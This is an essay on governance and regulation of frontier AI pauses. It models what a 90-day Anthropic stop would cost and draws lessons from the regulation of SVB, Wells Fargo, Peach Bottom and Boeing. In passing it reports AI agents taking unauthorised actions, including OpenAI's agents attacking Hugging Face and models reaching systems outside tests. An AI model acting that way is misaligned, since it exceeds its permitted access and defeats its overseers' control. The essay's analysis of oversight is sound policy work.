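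### Money, staff and courts

| | Ben & Jerry's | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the mission | An independent board with vetoes written into contracts and the charter | A promised ethics board, but no independent directors |
| Money | The owner held all the shares and funded the foundation | Google covered the losses |
| Staff | Worked under a chief executive whom the owner appointed | Worked under the founders, whom Google employed |
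| Courts | Directors sued twice, settling the first case and losing most of the second so far | No known lawsuit |
| Outcome | The owner replaced the independent directors | Google kept full control |

The Ben & Jerry's case suggests that an owner or management facing a veto will try to work around it. Unilever transferred the disputed business to Zinger before the directors sued. Managers at an AI company might similarly license a blocked model to a partner. OpenAI's safety committee alone would be vulnerable to this, because it has a veto but does not run the company. But the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors and refuse a sale of material assets, and the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive. Mission directors at both companies therefore have considerably more power than those at Ben & Jerry's had.

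They should still not expect a court to rule in time to help them. Castel's ruling came 21 months after the directors filed their second lawsuit, while a dispute over releasing a model may last only weeks. Delaware's Court of Chancery can move faster. In 2022 it scheduled a trial for about three months after Twitter sued Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company. But even a fast court can help only someone with the right to sue, so a company that creates a safety veto should state in writing who may enforce it.

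DeepMind's case suggests that a safety dispute inside a wholly owned laboratory might never become public. Researchers who wanted a pause would have to ask the parent company's executives, who could refuse without giving anyone outside a reason. The case also suggests that founders should secure protections before they take the money, while they can still refuse the deal.

OpenAI nearly lost its protections in a similar way. Its December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control. At the time, the Japanese investor SoftBank was making new funding conditional on OpenAI adopting a more conventional corporate structure. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed. No public official had that kind of power over DeepMind's owner.

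## What a stop costs and who pays

Google could refuse to let DeepMind go partly because it was paying DeepMind's bills. If the directors of an independent AI company order a stop, the company has to cover the cost itself. In late 2026 Anthropic had enough money to delay a new model for 90 days with little risk to its finances, and it could probably have survived even a 90-day halt of all sales. But it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which made a long stop much harder to afford.

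### Who bears each cost

| Cost | Who bears it | Protection from law or insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | The company, and so its stockholders | Usually none, because insurance against lost business covers events such as fires or cyberattacks and not a voluntary stop |
| Computing contracts | The company | None, unless a contract lets the company cancel |
| Staff who leave | The company | None |
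| A lower share price | Stockholders, including employees | None, unless someone misled them |
| Lawsuits by investors | The company, its insurers and occasionally the directors | Exculpation clauses, repayment by the company and liability insurance |
| Ground lost to rivals | The company, and the public if the rivals are less careful | None |
| Board seats | The directors | None, unless the people who elect them support the stop |

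Contracts often excuse a customer that cannot perform because of events outside its control. A company can rarely use such a clause when its own board chose to stop, but it might be able to if a government ordered the stop.

Directors are unlikely to lose money over a careful and honest decision. An exculpation clause helps protect them, and if they acted in good faith, section 145 of Delaware's corporation law also lets the company pay their legal costs and, when an outsider sues them, a settlement. If a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, the company normally cannot pay the settlement, because it would be paying itself. Insurers can, as they did for Boeing's directors, though policies generally exclude deliberate fraud. Directors are more likely to lose their seats, as three of the four who dismissed Altman did.

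A company can lose staff by carrying on as well as by stopping. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he said the laboratories were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives".

### Anthropic's money in autumn 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second, and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss makes the company look shorter of cash than it was, because it included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Excluding these charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, so its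 remaining costs were about $14.5 billion.

On 30 September Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (*Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正*, 2026). In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The other $2.0 billion of the $81.3 billion offering went to the seven co-founders for some of their own shares. Anthropic's reserves were therefore about $211 billion, ignoring fees and anything it had earned or spent since September.

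Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest by 2045. Anthropic may be able to avoid about $213.8 billion of the total, because those deals include termination rights or have conditions that must be met before they begin. Under some of the long-term contracts, it has to pay even for computers it does not use.

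Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). After a stop, Anthropic's income could therefore fall much faster than its bills.

### A 90-day stop

Sharma suggests that directors ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The example below compares a delay of one new model, while existing products stay on sale, with a halt of all sales. It rests on these assumptions:

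1. The 90 days are the quarter after the third quarter of 2026.
2. Without a stop, revenue would grow by 47% again, from $17.0 billion to $24.9 billion.
3. Costs would also grow by 47%, from $14.5 billion to $21.3 billion, because Anthropic orders computers before customers need them. A stop saves none of this.
4. If Anthropic delays the new model, revenue stays at $17.0 billion.
5. If Anthropic halts all sales, revenue falls to zero, but it pays no refunds or damages.

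| $ billion over 90 days | No stop | One model delayed | All sales halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.9 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Costs | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +3.6 | −4.3 | −21.3 |
| Revenue lost through the stop | – | 7.9 | 24.9 |
| Share of the $211 billion reserves used | – | 2% | 10% |

The delay would cost Anthropic $7.9 billion in sales, but the company would have to take only $4.3 billion from its reserves. The halt would cost about three times as much in sales and require about five times as much from the reserves.

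The estimate for the delay is probably too high, because revenue can grow without a new top model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind its rivals' in the third quarter, when revenue still grew by 47%. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, although Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale for much of it. If Anthropic still achieved half of the expected growth despite the delay, it would lose about $4 billion in sales and almost break even.

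The estimate for the halt is probably too low. In June 2026 Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, according to Kahn. Some of the customers could claim refunds or damages, and many others would move to a rival and stay there.

### The rest of the year

The computing contracts matter more after the 90 days. If a delayed model wins back no growth, revenue stays at $17.0 billion a quarter for the whole year. Anthropic would then be in a similar position to Wells Fargo, the bank whose growth American regulators capped in 2018. If only half of the business returns after a halt of all sales, revenue is $8.5 billion a quarter. Costs stay at $21.3 billion a quarter, or $85.2 billion for the year, including the $69.8 billion of committed payments.

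| $ billion over one year | One model delayed for 90 days | All sales halted for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 × 17.0 = 68.0 | 3 × 8.5 = 25.5 |
| Costs | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Shortfall | 17.2 | 59.7 |
| Share of reserves used | 8% | 28% |

Without the commitments, Anthropic could give up half its computers after the halt, when half its business had gone. It would save $26.2 billion, half of nine months' committed payments, and the shortfall would be $33.5 billion. The commitments therefore add almost 80% to the amount Anthropic must draw from its reserves because of the halt.

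Anthropic could still pay, but its bills rise later. If the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments, the remaining years average about $116 billion each. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs didn't change, Anthropic would use up its reserves in late 2030. It could last longer by ending some contracts, but the $447.5 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under deals without fixed amounts.

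Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of $630 billion in infrastructure deals, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its computing contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. A board planning a six-month stop could save several billion dollars by giving notice on the first day. However, SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival of Anthropic that might then get the computers.

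### Pausing training

A long training pause would leave much of Anthropic's computing without its intended use. By Kahn's account, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

A training pause might still save Anthropic money at first. In the third quarter the company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. If it moved customers onto computers freed by the pause, it could let some of those contracts end. This could save at most $5.0 billion a quarter, which is more than the $4.3 billion the 90-day delay takes from its reserves. The real saving would be smaller, because the contracts end on different dates and safety research also needs computers. The main cost of a training pause is the lost later sales of models the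 company did not build.

### The argument from competition

The larger objection to a stop is that rivals will continue. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It can still pause voluntarily, as it did with some training that summer, but a director who wants a pause can no longer cite a commitment that requires one.

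In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast but none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction. Amodei also thought democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far they could slow down. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI's representatives said they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing.

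The argument against pausing alone runs as follows:

1. Several companies can build similar models, so a dangerous ability will soon exist even if one company stops.
2. A company that pauses alone loses customers, researchers and its place among the leaders.
3. The rivals that gain from this are less careful.
4. A company needs to be among the leaders to influence how others build AI and how governments regulate it.
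5. Rivals will not pause because one company does.
6. A lone pause therefore leaves the danger in place and gives more power to less careful companies.
7. A board that cares about safety should therefore pause only if others do too.

The first premise holds better for misuse than for accidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI could have prevented by stopping its own tests.

The second premise depends on the length of the pause. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused its main training for two weeks, and both companies were still among the leaders afterwards. Neither case tests a year-long pause. Anthropic also kept using Mythos Preview internally, so it lost less ground than it would have if it had stopped work on the model.

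Companies have an obvious reason to believe the third premise about themselves. An example shows how much the argument depends on it. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. If one pauses for that year and the others carry on as before, the total chance falls from about 4% to about 3%. The pause raises the total only if it makes each rival more than a third more dangerous, perhaps because they rush to win the paused company's customers.

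Now suppose the company that pauses is much more careful than the others and has only a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its pause does harm if each rival becomes just 7% more dangerous. The argument against pausing is therefore strongest for the safest company and weak for an average one. Directors who hear it from their managers should ask for evidence that their company is the safest, preferably from someone outside the company.

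The fourth premise is plausible, but it can justify almost anything. A company that must stay in the lead to use its influence for safety can never use that influence to slow itself down, because it would then lose the lead. Directors could ask management to name a danger serious enough to justify giving up the lead.

There is little evidence on the fifth premise. Anthropic paused some training soon after OpenAI did, but because of unauthorised actions by its own models. The talks OpenAI described suggest the companies are at least willing to discuss a joint pause. A company that has already stopped might persuade others more easily, since it would be giving up billions of dollars itself, but the others might also just take its customers.

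Competition is one reason a pause is expensive, and a company's own contracts are another. Anthropic chose to sign its computing contracts, and each one made a later stop harder to afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead emphasize investors, who they argue are betting on speed and will not let companies slow down.

### Replies from critics

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.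 The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The statement mainly attacks the third premise. If Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, it has little reason to think the world is safer when it leads. But the signatures are weak evidence that Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

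Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies also needed to raise money at the time. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's recent training pause. This was a better answer than another warning, because a company that gives up revenue or research time to reduce a danger gives outsiders more reason to believe it takes the danger seriously.

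### What a stock market listing changes

Before its listing, Anthropic could hold back an unannounced model for months without telling the public. A listed company must publish its results every quarter and report some events within four business days, including the departure of its chief executive or a director. Nasdaq also generally requires prompt disclosure of news that is likely to move the share price. A halt of all sales would clearly qualify as such news, but a short hold on a model that nobody expected might not.

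These duties can also inform the public about safety. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in its 2 November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It might not have published this so soon if it had not been selling shares.

A secret stop is also harder to manage, because the staff who carry it out would have to know about it. If the stop would affect the share price, employees who know about it are not allowed to trade until the company announces it, so the company might need to bar many of those staff from selling shares.

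The stop itself would not break securities law. Investors who sue have to show that the company misled them, for example by promising a launch after the board had decided to halt it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers mistakes in the documents for a share offering. Investors suing under it do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and directors are liable unless they can show they made a reasonable investigation.

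Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83, so every $10 that the price falls below $83 could increase the damages by up to $9.8 billion. Anthropic would not have to pay for any part of the fall that it proved had another cause. An exculpation clause does not protect directors from these federal claims, although their insurance usually does.

Investors who sued over a delayed release would have a weak case, because Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safety tests might lead it to delay or withhold a model. A much larger stop might give them a stronger case. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, so investors could argue they had no fair warning of a halt. But they would have to show that the prospectus was misleading when Anthropic issued it, and a danger that appeared only later would not be enough.

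Stockholders can also lose far more than the company does. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price costs them $150 billion, many times the $7.9 billion of sales lost in the 90-day delay. Such a fall takes nothing from Anthropic's reserves, though it makes new capital more expensive. It is also a poor measure of the damage done by a stop, because shares can drop sharply without one. Anthropic's shares lost 27% in less than a week with no stop. They first traded at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

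Public investors can do little except sell or sue. Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* discloses that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. Employees have more influence, because a stop needs their cooperation. About 5,300 of them reportedly held shares worth $232 billion on the first day of trading (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably own much more than recent ones.

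Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). If a stop then cut the share price by 20%, employees would lose about $42 billion on the rest, or almost $8 million each on average. OpenAI's employees rebelled in 2023 while a share sale was pending, and Anthropic's staff would have a similar reason to resist a stop. That reason should weaken over the next year as the restrictions end. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that insider sales could push the price down during that period. But employees who have sold their shares can better afford to support a stop, or to resign if the board refuses to order one.

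## How regulators have stopped banks, reactors and aircraft makers

A board that is unwilling to accept these consequences may never order a stop, but in some industries a public authority can order one anyway. American regulators have closed a bank a day after a run on its deposits, kept another from growing for seven years, shut a nuclear power station for two years and limited how many aircraft Boeing could build. They had strong legal powers in every case but tended to use them late.

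### Capital thresholds for banks

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Banks borrow most of the money they lend, so even small losses can leave a bank with little capital unable to repay its depositors. In the 1980s American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels.

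The table uses the simplest measure, core capital as a share of total assets. Other ratios give more weight to riskier assets, and a bank's worst result determines its category.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and its growth is limited |
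| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must also take at least one stronger measure, such as ordering a sale of shares, a new election of directors or the dismissal of senior managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | The regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or a similar takeover within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $6 billion of capital. If it writes off $3.5 billion of bad loans, its capital falls to 2.6% of its assets, and the regulator can order the election of a new board. If the bank then loses another $600 million, its capital falls below 2% of its assets and the 90 days begin. The regulator does not have to prove that the directors did anything wrong or that the bank will fail. It can choose another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which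 insures deposits, agrees that that course would work better.

The FDIC usually becomes the receiver. As receiver, it takes over the powers of the bank's directors, officers and stockholders. It can sell the bank, run it through a temporary "bridge bank" or wind it up.

Regulators can also remove a bank's directors and ban them from the industry. They must show that a director's misconduct, such as a breach of duty or an unsafe practice, harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the director. They must also show that it involved personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Directors are entitled to a hearing, but the regulator can suspend them immediately if the bank needs protection. Poor performance alone does not meet this test, so regulators often negotiate departures instead.

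### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its capital. Accounting rules allowed SVB to leave these losses out of its capital ratios, so it counted as well capitalised until it failed, and the capital thresholds never required anyone to act.

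In November 2021 Federal Reserve staff considered lowering SVB's governance rating but decided to gather more support first, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In a letter of May 2022, the Federal Reserve (2022) gave the bank until 31 August to correct serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until that August. When SVB failed seven months later, it had 31 unresolved safety warnings, three times the average at similar banks.

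On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds, and its parent company said it was raising capital. The next day depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion within eight hours, about a quarter of all deposits, according to California's banking regulator, the DFPI (2023). The bank ended the day about $958 million short of cash. The regulator seized it on 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) described the bank as having been in "sound financial condition" before the run, which is hard to accept given the losses on its bonds.

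The FDIC first moved the insured deposits to a bank it had created to hold them, as Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* reported. But most of the money was above the insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor. On 12 March the government guaranteed all of it to stop the panic from spreading. The FDIC then ran SVB as a bridge bank under a new chief executive and sold most of it to First Citizens Bank about two weeks later. It estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

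The delay has two main explanations. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure first on SVB's directors and managers, but also on its own supervisors, who did not make the bank fix known problems quickly enough. It attributed this partly to weaker rules and a less assertive approach to supervision. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervisors had concentrated on compliance and governance and neglected the financial risks that destroyed the bank. The letter of May 2022 supports both accounts. The supervisors correctly judged the board to be weak and could have pressed it harder, but better committees and audits alone would not have recovered $15 billion of losses.

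### The cap on Wells Fargo

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. Two regulators issued orders over the bank's sales practices in September 2016. On 2 February 2018 a third, the Federal Reserve, barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which The Gazette put at $1.95 trillion in assets.

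The cap did not stop the bank's existing business. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, as long as its average assets over two quarters stayed below the limit. According to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), the cap would end only after these steps:

1. Within 60 days, the board submits a plan to improve its own oversight, including how it will hold senior managers accountable and get reliable reports on risk. The company submits a second plan for managing risk.
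2. The Federal Reserve accepts both plans, and the company puts them into effect.
3. Outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve review the changes.
4. The Federal Reserve confirms in writing that the company has met the conditions.

The board or one of its committees also had to report on progress every quarter. All 16 directors signed the order and agreed on the company's behalf not to contest it in court. The Federal Reserve wrote to each of them that the board had failed to meet its expectations. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. American Banker's *Fed's stinging Wells rebuke puts all banks on notice* described this as a decision by the bank's own board. The Federal Reserve therefore got four new directors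 without having to prove anyone was dishonest. In 2020 John Stumpf, the chief executive during much of the scandal, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine from another regulator.

Wells Fargo's executives expected to finish the work in 2018. But the Federal Reserve rejected the bank's plans several times, and chief executive Tim Sloan stepped down in early 2019, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). His successor, Charlie Scharf, submitted a plan in 2020 and an outside review in 2024. The Federal Reserve lifted the asset cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order the following March (Federal Reserve, 2026).

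Wells Fargo had estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. By one measure cited by InvestmentNews, it lost about $39 billion of profit over the whole period, or more than $5 billion a year. A limit on growth costs little at first but more as competitors expand. *Risk.net* calculated in *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* that other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% while Wells Fargo's hardly changed.

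This cost gave the directors a strong reason to finish the repairs, because the cap had no end date and they could not lift it themselves. By contrast, OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming when it paused some of its training in 2026.

### Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The report came from engineers whom the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, had hired from General Electric to make its staff more professional. They had already told the company's managers, without success.

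The NRC received the tip on 24 March. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the working reactor within 36 hours (the other was already closed for refuelling). According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), for at least five months control room staff had at times slept or been inattentive, especially on the night shift, and plant managers knew or should have known about it.

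The NRC acted because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). It did not have to show that an accident was likely. The company had to get the NRC's approval of a detailed plan before restarting either reactor.

There had been warnings for more than two years. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator apparently asleep. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by operators and wrote to its chairman and chief executive, James Everett. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check one another's plants. INPO first told Everett of declining performance after an inspection in December 1984, and a year later it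 gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating.

INPO took these warnings to Everett and the company's president, John Austin, with little effect. INPO's president, Zack Pate, briefed a special committee of the board only in August 1987, five months after the shutdown, at the committee's request. By then management was attributing the problem to the plant and its operators. In September Austin told Pate that outside consultants had found no fault with the head office. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that they had found fault with it, and that he had made this clear to Austin and Everett weeks earlier.

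The company submitted its first recovery plan in August 1987. In October the NRC put off further review because the plan did not deal with the company's inability to find and correct its own problems. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to Robert Harrison, the chairman of the board's special committee, calling what had happened "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blaming corporate managers who had ignored or played down problems for years. He argued that a reorganisation that kept the same managers would not help. Apparently nobody at the head office had lost their job, although many people at the plant had.

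Pate sent copies for every director and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and senior officials at the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and commented that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988).

The board seems to have disagreed. By 7 March Austin had retired, and the directors had elected Joseph Paquette to replace him and, in April, to succeed Everett as chairman and chief executive. They put Corbin McNeill, a former naval officer on loan from another power company, in charge of nuclear operations, according to Paquette's (1988) announcement to the NRC. In April Paquette told the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary, as the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records. Everett remained a director until October, when the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported his resignation.

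The NRC allowed Peach Bottom to restart in April 1989, two years after closing it. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but tiny compared with the cost of not running the plant. The NRC also fined 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. Most of the operators kept their jobs after retraining.

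INPO could not close the plant or dismiss anyone. Its letter had influence because the NRC had already closed the plant, the insurer and co-owners would learn what INPO thought, and the directors who received it were not responsible for the failures it described. INPO had earlier relied on private warnings to the chief executive, and the plant had continued to run badly for more than two years.

The case does not support Pate's advice on independent monitors. He thought the company was adding too many of them and that they would weaken the authority of its ordinary managers, and he noted that the operators had resented the General Electric engineers. That may be true, but those engineers were the ones who reported the sleeping operators.

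### Boeing's production limit

After a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type for inspection. On 24 January it set out how they could return to service, but refused to let Boeing go ahead with its plan to build more than 38 737 MAX aircraft a month.

The FAA also sent more inspectors to the factories of Boeing and its main supplier. In late February it gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to fix its quality problems. Boeing delivered the plan in May. It included six measures of factory performance, such as the hours spent redoing work and the number of jobs left unfinished as an aircraft moved down the line. Boeing's managers and the FAA could follow these figures while the limit was in force.

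Boeing's leadership also changed, though the FAA did not order it. In March 2024 the chief executive, David Calhoun, announced that he would leave by the end of the year, and the board's chairman said he would not stand for re-election. Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August.

In October 2025, 21 months after setting the limit, the FAA raised it from 38 to 42 aircraft a month. The limit's cost to Boeing is unclear. The company lost $11.8 billion in 2024, but for much of that year it built fewer than 38 aircraft a month anyway, because it was working more slowly and carefully and because workers went on strike in the autumn. The limit mattered more because it kept Boeing from returning to faster production until the FAA was satisfied.

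For years the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after the two 737 MAX crashes. In June 2024 the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that before the door plug accident the agency had been too "hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to inspect everything itself. In September 2025 it again let Boeing's staff issue some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a practice it had stopped in 2019.

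### How long the regulators waited

In each of these cases, a regulator knew of a related problem long before the stop.

| Company | Earlier warning | Stop | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Electric | NRC inspector sees an operator apparently asleep, June 1985 | Shutdown, March 1987 | 21 months |
| Wells Fargo | Two other regulators issue orders over sales practices, September 2016 | Growth cap, February 2018 | 17 months |
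| SVB | Supervisors criticise the board, May 2022 | Closure, March 2023 | 9 months |
| Boeing | FAA begins formal actions over the removal of parts, 2019 | Production limit, January 2024 | At least 4 years |

These intervals partly reflect hindsight, since regulators receive many warnings that lead to nothing. But the same pattern appears in other countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

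An AI regulator would probably have less time to act. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months after their unauthorised activity began. None of the four regulators in the table acted within two months of the earlier warning, although the NRC acted within a week of receiving the tip about Peach Bottom.

A bank regulator has a reason to delay that an AI regulator would not have. If the bank regulator announces that a bank is weak, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure it was trying to prevent. A public order to hold back an AI model may hurt the company's share price, but it does not make the model more dangerous.

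### Triggers that can be measured

Fixed thresholds are meant to prevent delay. A regulator who must act when a bank's capital falls below 2% has little room to wait for better news, and the bank knows in advance what will happen.

AI has no equally reliable number. The amount of computing used to train a model is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing. Test scores are a more direct guide, but companies usually run the tests themselves, and the tests may miss some of a model's abilities. Even a precise measure can leave out the main risk, which is why SVB's capital ratios were good until it failed.

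Incidents may be better triggers for a halt. Regulators did not need a theory of reactor safety to see that a sleeping operator was unacceptable. A rule for AI could require a company to suspend a type of test whenever a model reaches a system outside the test, until an independent reviewer has examined the cause. Like incident reporting, this rule would depend on staff recognising the incident. It would also not prevent a catastrophe that was a model's first serious incident, so regulators would still need tests.

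Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another kind of trigger, based on an AI company publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. The company would also state in advance which checks must be complete before it takes the next step, such as a larger training run. They acknowledge that the two times alone would not show whether a model is safe. But an unfinished review is easy to recognise, and the company would have to wait for the result.

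### Inspectors who do not depend on the company

The NRC posts resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and teams of supervisors continuously examine large banks. Inspectors on site can look at what staff do as well as what managers report, but they do not see everything. The NRC learned from a tip that operators were sleeping on duty, and much of the sleeping happened between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the staff-level access Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to outside evaluators does not make those evaluators supervisors. A bank supervisor does not depend on a single bank for pay, and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally restrict what the bank does. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would employ supervisors inside each company. These supervisors could stop training runs above a set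 size, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

The companies could create this system by contract, without waiting for a law. Banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. INPO is a more recent example of an industry inspecting itself, though it had to rely on the NRC's power at Peach Bottom. An AI company could also leave such an arrangement when a stop became expensive, unless the contract made leaving cost more than stopping.

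A common fund would deal with a supervisor's dependence on the companies' money, but the supervisor would still depend on their knowledge. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because they understood the aircraft best. An AI supervisor would have the same difficulty, since few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model and those companies can pay far more than a public agency. Many supervisors would probably come from the companies they inspect. The nuclear industry had similar ties, and one NRC commissioner abstained from the vote to restart Peach Bottom because he had once been a director of Philadelphia Electric.

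### A licence to withhold

A nuclear plant cannot run without a licence, and an airline cannot fly a new Boeing aircraft until the aircraft has a safety certificate. This puts the burden of proof on the company. Philadelphia Electric had to persuade the NRC that it could run Peach Bottom safely, and lost money every month until it did. If the NRC had needed to prove in court that the plant was dangerous, the company would have had much more reason to argue and delay.

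American AI companies do not need a general licence to train or sell a model, so regulators have no such licence to withhold. If they did, a limit like the Wells Fargo asset cap might work better than a shutdown. A regulator could freeze the amount of computing a company uses for training but let it keep selling its existing models, so customers would keep their service and the company could still pay its staff and suppliers. But this cap would be looser than the one on Wells Fargo, because AI companies keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing. The regulator would have to lower the limit from time to time or combine it with tests.

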